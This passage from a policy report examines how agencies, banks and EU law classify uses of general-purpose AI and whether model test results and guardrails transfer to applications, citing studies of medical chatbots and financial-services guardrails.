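The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI. Both versions of the chatbot use the same model, and all these duties come from the decision to let it rule on passes.

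### What the federal inventories show

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the inventories for 2023 to 2025. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before, and classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026), including one called "Summarization of Clinical Data". Summarising a lengthy report, by contrast, is on OMB's list of common office uses.

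Growth in the inventories is a poor measure of growth in AI use. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected better reporting as well as new uses. She also cited NASA, which went from fewer than 20 listed uses to 425.

The inventories are weakest on controls. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk measures. An agency may have tested a system without recording it, so the public cannot tell from the inventory whether these uses had controls.

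The boundary of the top tier has also moved. The Biden administration's version covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the current one covers AI whose output is the principal basis for it. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the top tier and eight into it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a rebuilt version of the government's data, agencies also listed 110 uses, separate from the 445, as presumed high-impact but not actually so.

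Whether AI used in hiring counts as high-impact depends heavily on how that category is worded. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, disagreed, telling FedScoop that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will logically have a large influence on who gets the job.

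OPM was responding to a real problem, because agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, so the category no longer separated riskier uses from safer ones. But Anex-Ries has the stronger argument, because OPM's exemption depends on how carefully officials review the AI's work, which an intake form cannot show. Khlaaf and colleagues had already listed people's tendency to stop checking the AI's work as a hazard for Codex. Monitoring could reveal whether officials were really reviewing each candidate, but it is among the practices the exemption makes optional.

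### Banks and the models their guidance leaves out

Banks have long kept inventories of their models, mostly statistical ones such as credit scores. In April 2026 US regulators replaced the guidance they had used since 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank records its models and judges how "material" each one is. Materiality combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure, which is how much the business depends on the model's output. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. More material models warrant more rigorous testing and oversight. The bank makes these judgements itself, but the guidance recommends "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made.

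If a model is immaterial at first, the guidance also allows a bank to do no more than record it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. If the bank extends a model beyond its original application, it should consider analysing the new use and reviewing the existing controls. Both practices would suit a general-purpose model.

However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves banks to work out suitable controls for whatever it doesn't cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), published the same month, described banks racing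 to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots.

Supervisors have since started to fill the gap. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. OCC (2026) followed in the autumn with a framework for federal examiners. It is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, for which it uses the term "Super Intelligence", in line with an executive order of October 2026.

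The OCC's framework starts with a documented purpose and a list of what the system may do. It suggests setting the risk tier by the consequences of a failure, how much the system may do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This is a good basis for sorting the uses of a general-purpose model. If a bank builds 50 tools on one model, the technology is equally advanced in all of them, so a reviewer can't use that to decide which ones to worry about.

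### Duties set by the developer

The last question on IBM's form is about the model's terms, in which the developer, rather than the deployer, sorts uses. Developers' usage policies permit some uses, prohibit others and attach extra duties to a third group. Anthropic's policy of September 2025, for example, required deployers to have a qualified professional review advice in areas such as law, health care and finance before it reached a consumer, and to disclose that they had used AI. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

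The developer writes these categories, but the deployer usually decides whether a product belongs in one, which can be hard. A deployer in Numan's position would have to decide where explaining a blood test becomes diagnosis before knowing which duties applied. It would also have a financial incentive to classify its product as explanation, since paying a clinician to read every answer could cost more than the rest of the service.

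### The office assistant and the undeclared use

All these schemes assume that somebody can describe each use separately, but a general office assistant does not fit this assumption. The first question on IBM's form is what problem the AI will solve. An organisation that buys an assistant for all its staff can only answer that it will help with whatever they are working on.

OMB accepts that agencies cannot separately report every instance of AI in commercial software. It lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once for all its offices, including drafting documents, summarising reports, generating code and sorting email. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) therefore has one list for individual uses and another for consolidated ones.

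Suppose a manager at an agency pastes 60 job applications into the assistant and asks for the best ten. The agency's inventory already lists the assistant under drafting and summarising. OMB requires agencies to report any high-impact use individually, even if it appears on the common list, but this works only if the manager realises that choosing applicants is a different use from summarising reports. An organisation can publish a list of tasks that always need their own form, but it still relies on busy people to fill one in.

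Some uses are never listed in the inventory. Agencies report their own uses, and Brookings notes that the federal lists leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body set up in 2025. Other uses are listed one year and missing the next. The FBI listed its use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, in 2023, but FedScoop found no such entry in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. The two lists don't show whether the FBI stopped using the service or only stopped reporting it. The 2025 instructions partly address this by requiring agencies to list a discontinued use as "retired" for one more year.

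### When 200 uses meet four updates

Even a complete inventory goes out of date when the model changes. An organisation with 200 uses and four model updates a year would need 800 assessments a year to reassess every use after each update. At one working day per assessment, those 800 would take one person more than three and a half years.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) explains why it is unsafe to keep the old results. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in risk modelling at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, run the same task many times, because a language model can answer differently each time, and record how often each answer occurs. They then change the prompt, for instance by adding a borrower's age or sex, and measure how far the pattern of answers shifts. The results hold only for the model, prompt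 and settings tested, so even a similar model needs new tests.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that repeated testing costs money. With 100 runs of the original task and 100 for each of four variations, one assessment would take 500 runs, and 800 assessments would take 400,000. Software can run the tests, but someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Garcia-Lorite and Merino did this by hand for their two examples.

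The IBM design records the risks of a model separately from those of its use, so an organisation could assess each of the four model versions and each of the 200 uses once, for a total of 204 assessments. But some questions depend on both the model and the use, such as whether the model's terms permit that use, and there are still 800 pairings. The model's behaviour in the application also depends on the pairing, so reusing forms cuts the work of identifying risks much more than the work of testing for them.

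The usual answer is to group similar uses into classes and assess each class together. The table compares the yearly workload, assuming ten classes.

| Approach | Assessments a year |
|---|---:|
| Reassess every use at every update | 800 |
| Assess models and uses separately | 204, plus checks on up to 800 pairings |
| Reassess ten classes at every update | 40 |

A drawback of grouping uses is that every use in a class gets the same rating. "Generating first drafts of documents", one of the items on OMB's list, could cover both an invitation to a staff party and a letter refusing someone a benefit. Rating the class by its typical member would give the letter too little scrutiny, while rating it by its worst member would require an impact assessment for the invitation. It makes sense to take the dangerous uses out of the class and assess them individually, as OMB requires, but the organisation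 must first know about them.

Testing a class of uses can also miss a failure confined to one use. Suppose a class contains 20 uses and a tester checks 100 outputs, five from each. If one use fails 5% of the time, the tester has about a 77% chance of seeing none of its failures. Checking 60 outputs from that use would reduce the chance to about 5%, but doing the same for all 20 uses would mean checking 1,200 outputs, which would undo most of the effort saved by grouping.

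Grouping uses into classes also makes new uses easier to miss. Once an organisation has approved "drafting", a team that starts to draft safety instructions for machinery can reasonably believe it already has permission. The team doesn't report the new use, and the class keeps the risk rating it received when it covered only letters and minutes.

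## How the law decides what a general-purpose model is for

A team that interprets "drafting" to include safety instructions may break an internal rule. Under the EU's AI Act, a similar change of use can move a system into a stricter legal category and make a different company responsible for it. The Act relies on intended purpose, an idea European law has long applied to products such as medical devices. The maker states what a product is for, and that stated use determines which rules apply. The makers of IDx-DR could specify a camera, a minimum age and one disease, but the maker of an office assistant may state only that it helps people with their work.

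### A law about uses, extended to models

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses, with bans on a few practices, heavy duties for "high-risk" uses and lighter duties for some others. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an overview updated in October 2026.

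The Council's negotiating text of December 2022 would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use. Providers could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. The final Act, adopted in 2024, dropped this plan and created separate duties for general-purpose models. A product can now fall under the high-risk rules, the model rules, or both.

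| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a product in | Its intended purpose | The range of tasks the model can do |
| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security | Technical documentation, information for builders, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| Heavier duties | None beyond these | For models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
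| Main supervisor | National authorities, with exceptions | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duties apply from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

Both tracks place most duties on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A product can therefore have two providers. If a software company builds an office assistant on another company's model, the software company is the system's provider and the other company is the model's.

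### Purpose, the high-risk list and a change of hands

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence of this intention is the provider's own instructions, sales and promotional texts, statements and technical documents. The next definition covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but the definitions treat it as separate from the system's purpose. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law.

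Article 6 then gives two routes into the high-risk category. One is for products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. This route would not apply to a scribe like TORTUS if a company sold it in the EU as a device that makers may certify themselves. It would apply if the scribe expanded into clinical decisions and so moved into Class IIa, which generally requires an outside assessment.

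The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example.

A use on the list can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm gives examples from the Commission's draft guidelines, including systems that classify documents or reorganise information without assessing the case at hand. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people by automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them. Software that files job applications by department could therefore be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants almost certainly could not. This rule is stricter than the advice from OPM in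 the United States, under which an official's independent review can keep a hiring tool out of the top tier.

Article 25 covers what happens when a system changes hands or purpose. A deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
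- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last case, Article 25(1)(c), expressly includes general-purpose systems. It seems to imply that such a system is usually not high-risk at first but becomes so when someone gives it a high-risk purpose. The Commission has since proposed a reading under which many of these systems would be high-risk from the start.

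### When a provider states no limits

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" if its provider presents it as broadly useful across contexts and functions and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. The system then counts as high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies particularly where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

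A provider cannot avoid this by excluding uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation, examples or positioning of the product effectively provides for or promotes those uses. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies and advertising.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the vendor Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that disagreed with them would need to document its reasons. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year.

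As of early December 2026, the May draft still appears to be the latest version, so the wording of paragraph 12 could change. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which do not appear to have been published either. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among several planned documents, along with guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

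### An office assistant that screens applicants

Suppose a Belgian transport company buys an office assistant that a software vendor built on another company's model. Staff use it for letters and meeting minutes. A year later, the personnel department starts pasting in job applications and asking the assistant to rank the candidates. Assume that the high-risk rules already apply and the final guidelines keep paragraph 12 as it is.

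Before the change, the transport company is a deployer. Afterwards, the system is high-risk because ranking applicants is a listed use and involves profiling. Who is responsible for it depends on how the vendor presented the assistant.

| The vendor's wording | Provider of the screening system | What the vendor owes the employer |
|---|---|---|
| "For any task in any department", with no limits | The vendor | A system that meets the high-risk requirements, with instructions for its use |
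| The terms exclude hiring, but a sales video shows the assistant ranking CVs | The vendor | The same |
| The contract, instructions and sales material all exclude hiring | Probably the employer, under Article 25(1)(c) | No documents or assistance under Article 25(2) |

Under the wording in the first row, the vendor's assistant is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, so the vendor is responsible even before anyone uses it to screen an applicant. The personnel department's decision does not change that, and the employer remains a deployer. The employer must still follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to help make decisions about them.

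The vendor in the second row has tried to avoid responsibility and failed, because its video promotes the use that its terms exclude.

In the third row, the employer has given the assistant a purpose that the vendor consistently ruled out. The employer therefore becomes the provider and must carry out the risk management, write the technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It can do the assessment itself for hiring systems. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside body to assess them, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

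The same regulation rewrote Article 25(2), which governs what the original provider owes the new one. The original provider must cooperate closely and, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The vendor in the third row has done so, which means the employer would have to document the vendor's system without the vendor's help.

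Article 25(4) might still entitle the employer to the vendor's help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model or component for it, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This paragraph has no exemption for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use, but it would be odd for a vendor that is exempt under one paragraph to owe much the same help under another. Mistakes are now more expensive because the July amendment made breaches of either paragraph punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

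It is also unclear how much use amounts to a new purpose. A personnel department that adopts the assistant as its standard screening tool has plausibly modified the assistant's purpose. A manager who pastes in 60 applications one afternoon looks more like foreseeable misuse, but Article 25 does not define the boundary between the two. Since an employer cannot rely on this distinction, one that wants to stay a deployer would be wise to forbid staff in writing from screening applications with the assistant and check that they obey.

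In this case, national authorities would oversee both the vendor and the employer, because the vendor did not develop the underlying model. If it had, the AI Office would supervise the vendor's assistant, while the employer would remain under its national authority.

### Does this make every assistant high-risk?

Almost any capable chat assistant can rank CVs, mark exams and assess loan applications, and its provider can easily foresee that customers will ask it to. Critics of paragraph 12 can therefore argue that the paragraph makes nearly every general-purpose system high-risk. A provider would have to manage the risks of hiring, credit and exam marking before selling an assistant that most people use for email. Under Khlaaf's method, it would have to assess each of those uses separately. On a literal reading, a company that used the assistant only to write party invitations would also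 be deploying a high-risk system, and would have to keep logs and appoint overseers.

The Act's wording gives this objection some support. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider intends and specifies, whereas under paragraph 12, intention is inferred partly from the provider's silence. Paragraph 12 also widens the purpose based on what is foreseeable, although the Act defines foreseeable misuse as outside the purpose. And if most general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start, Article 25(1)(c) would rarely apply to one.

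The history of the Act supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Council's 2022 text contained a similar rule, which the legislators dropped. They may have done so because they preferred duties for models, not because they thought a system sold for every purpose should escape the high-risk rules. Article 75(2) of the final Act expressly covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, and lets national authorities work with the AI Office when they suspect that such a system breaks the rules.

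Providers can reply that they are able to limit these uses, and the Commission's draft gives them a reason to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, already restrict some uses in their usage policies. A company that sells to businesses can exclude hiring from its contracts, leave recruitment out of its advertisements and train its sales staff accordingly. It can also instruct the assistant to refuse hiring tasks. A provider would have to test these refusals separately, because Lei and colleagues tested whether models keep to one narrow purpose, not whether a general assistant avoids a few listed uses.

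This reply largely answers the worry that every assistant must be high-risk, because a provider can leave the category by giving up customers who want to screen applicants or score borrowers. If a company advertises an assistant for every task, it seems fair to hold it responsible for those tasks.

But the consistent descriptions that paragraph 12 asks for don't prevent excluded uses. A vendor could exclude hiring in every document and still let the product rank CVs on request. Its customers would then bear the provider's duties. The draft is rather lenient with such a vendor, given how strict it is about careless marketing.

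EU legislators took a different approach to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a ban added to the Act by Regulation 2026/1744 has covered systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. The recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, mention refusal training, input and output filters, and abuse detection. A provider would not meet this standard merely by prohibiting such images in its terms.

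A test like this suits general-purpose systems better because it depends on what the product does when someone asks. It would be harder to apply to hiring, since ranking applicants is lawful and many employers want to do it. Critics of paragraph 12 can also cite the ban to argue that when legislators wanted a foreseeable result to count alongside the intended purpose, they wrote that into the law.

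### The new dates

Employers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to employers that screen applicants with AI.

The legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. They published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, so the delay leaves companies less certain how to prepare.

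Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. This grace period makes sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but an office assistant may receive a new model several times a year, and its provider would struggle to argue each time that the design had not changed significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

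### What builders learn about the model

The duties in the track for models have applied for longer, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

One of these duties concerns businesses that build on a model. As Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, advises small British companies, they can now ask their suppliers for information that the law requires model providers to prepare. Under Article 53, the provider must give the builder of an AI system enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet the builder's own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

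- the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, and the kinds of system it can go into
- its acceptable use policy and licence
- its architecture, number of parameters and release date
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider curated them, where applicable.

Some of this would help with the intake form that Piorkowski and colleagues designed. A data scientist who needs to know whether the developer removed hateful content from the training data could check the description of how the data was curated. But a general statement that the provider "filtered harmful material" might satisfy the Act's list without answering the question, because the Act does not specify how much detail is required.

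The list does not include test results. Providers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluations and adversarial tests in detail for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request the documents. Builders have no right to see these documents or to inspect the training data beyond the public summary, and providers may protect their trade secrets. The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk does not have to prepare the listed information for builders at all, although builders can download the model and test it.

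Even a provider that shared everything it knew could not say how often its model will fail in a particular application, which is the most important number for that application. The provider of the model behind the Belgian assistant doesn't know which jobs the transport company advertises, who applies, or what the personnel department types, so someone has to measure the failures in that setting.

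### When a modifier becomes a provider

A builder can also become the provider of a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides companies into those that provide a model, train it further, integrate it into a product or deploy it. One company can do several of these things, so it needs to know when further training makes it legally responsible for a model someone else developed.

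Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

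If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other. A company that crosses the threshold for a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

Few companies will reach these thresholds. A hospital that trained a model further on its own X-rays would almost certainly remain far below them, and the other forms of adaptation (instructions, added documents and connected tools) involve no training. Computing power is easy to count, which is an advantage in a legal rule. But it poorly measures how much a model's risk has changed, because a short instruction can turn a drafting tool into one that ranks applicants.

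Article 25 of the EU AI Act is meant to cover a change of use through the rules for high-risk systems. A company that changes a model's use with a short instruction does not become the provider of the model, but it may become the provider of a high-risk system. A company that releases a product under its own name is already the provider of that system, however little it changed the model. The duties therefore fall on the company that chose the use, though the company that trained the model still holds most of the information about it.

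### Medical chatbots in the United States

US law also depends on what a maker intends, but it has no equivalent of paragraph 12. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. An app that offers to tell users whether their chest pain is a heart attack fits this description. A general chatbot does not fit it merely because it can answer the same question, so its developer can put it on the market without FDA authorisation as long as nothing shows that the developer intends a medical use.

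The FDA doesn't have to accept the developer's word for this. Its regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, lets the agency infer a company's "objective intent" from its claims, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances can include people using the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose it doesn't advertise. The regulation protects the maker of an authorised device if the only evidence is that it knew health care providers were using the device in another way. That protection would not cover a general chatbot that the FDA has never authorised and that people consult on their own.

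OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about health, because its own analysis counted them. The FDA could cite that knowledge as evidence of intended use. It would still have to show that the company intended the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, and many health questions concern neither. It is unclear whether asking what a blood pressure reading means counts as either, and much the same uncertainty troubled the participants in Numan's workshop.

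Congress has exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it advises health care professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients cannot use this exemption. A developer that advertised one for diagnosing patients would therefore need to deal with the FDA, while a competitor that offered the same model without medical claims might not. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 did not change the legal test.

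The EU may not be much stricter on this particular use. Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients and systems that decide who is eligible for public health care, but not systems that answer ordinary health questions. Paragraph 12 can make a listed use part of a system's purpose, but it cannot add new uses to the list. For its health answers to make it high-risk, a general chatbot would have to qualify through the product route. It would first have to count as a medical device under a separate EU law, which also depends on the maker's stated purpose. If a developer makes no medical claims, its chatbot could therefore be classed as high-risk because someone might use it to rank job applicants, while the health advice it gives every day has no effect on its classification.

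## Whether test results and safeguards carry over from model to application

A developer can publish its model's score on medical exam questions without making any medical claims. A company that builds a symptom checker on that model will want to reuse the score, the developer's safety results and perhaps a ready-made guardrail, because testing everything again takes time and money. Researchers have tested how much a company can reuse, mostly in medicine and finance.

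### From exam scores to patients' decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

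The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

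When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate on conditions at more than 40%.

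For a hazard analysis, the course of action matters more than the diagnosis, because a person who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital. Users' choices of action were not detectably better or worse with the chatbots than with a search engine. But an assessor who relied on the models' own score for naming conditions would have expected failure in about one case in 20, whereas users failed to name them in about two cases out of three.

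### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see how often the model had mentioned a relevant condition at all.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16 conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

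More of the loss came afterwards, when users had to pick an answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but only about a third of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

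Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The researchers took 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the runs were either all right or all wrong about the course of action. The scenarios in which simulated patients had trouble naming conditions were also not the ones in which people did. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the gap between test results and real use to the one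 between a drug's effects in a test tube and in the human body.

The study's participants were not ill, and a paid volunteer who reads about a headache may take less care than someone who has one. The ten scenarios cover little of medicine. All three models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the exact percentages should not go into a risk rating for a chatbot released in 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit.

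### Newer models and better interviews

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested whether a chatbot is more accurate when it asks users for more information. In the Fitbit app, 13,917 users described their real symptoms to one of five versions of a research chatbot, assigned at random. One version was ordinary chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, restricted to health topics. The other four were instructed to ask follow-up questions and were about 28% more accurate on average. Versions that asked standard questions from medical training included the right diagnosis among their five suggestions in 78% of cases, compared with 72% for versions that chose their own questions. The researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that participants reported getting from a health care provider.

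This is good evidence that an application's design can recover some of the performance a model loses in conversation. But Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it or did next. They attribute the Oxford result largely to users giving incomplete or misleading information. The Oxford figures suggest that this problem accounts for less than half of the loss, and a better interview would not help people who overlook the right answer when the chatbot gives it.

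A test of a finished product, ChatGPT Health, was less encouraging. OpenAI launched this version of its chatbot for health questions in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. No patients took part, so the failures came from the product alone. However, the cases were designed as a stress test, so the figure does not show how often real users get such advice.

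Test results for a model may not apply to a product built on it, even when user behavior is not a factor. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's API, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health may use the same version of a model with different instructions, tools and safeguards. Researchers often test through the API because it is easier to control, but patients use the other two.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three trials of doctors using AI, which show some improvement over time. In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on tasks about managing patients but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis compared with the usual resources, whether doctors received it as a first or a second opinion. Even then, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI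 alone. A deployer that expects professional users to catch the model's errors would still need to measure how often they do.

Recent evidence about the public is more limited. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), a trial with 6,360 participants, compares AI help with an ordinary web search. It finished in July 2025, but its investigators do not appear to have published the results. Basu (2026), commenting on a trial of a chatbot that helps refer patients to specialists, notes that most evaluations still use simulated settings, where a wrong answer has no consequences for a patient.

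### Guardrails outside their own field

A deployer can also reuse a guardrail that somebody else trained. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg, the financial data company, tested how well this works in their own business. They drew up a taxonomy of 14 categories of risky content, based on the legal duties of firms that invest money, firms that arrange trades, and the vendors that supply both with technology.

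Some categories, such as offensive language and personal information, would appear on any list. Others make sense mainly in finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers advice on whether to buy a share, and "financial services misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and bribery. The taxonomy also allows for a particular country's rules and a particular product's needs.

The researchers collected test material at four events by red-teaming several question-answering systems for finance. Trained annotators labelled 5,898 of the questions and 772 of the answers as unsafe. Experts wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

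The team ran four openly available guardrails on this material, first with their standard instructions and then with the financial categories added. Each guardrail is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

| Guardrail | Instructions | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe answers caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | Standard | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
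| Llama Guard 3 | Standard | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | Standard | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | Standard | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard | Finance added | 2% | under 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Finance added | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Finance added | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Finance added | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

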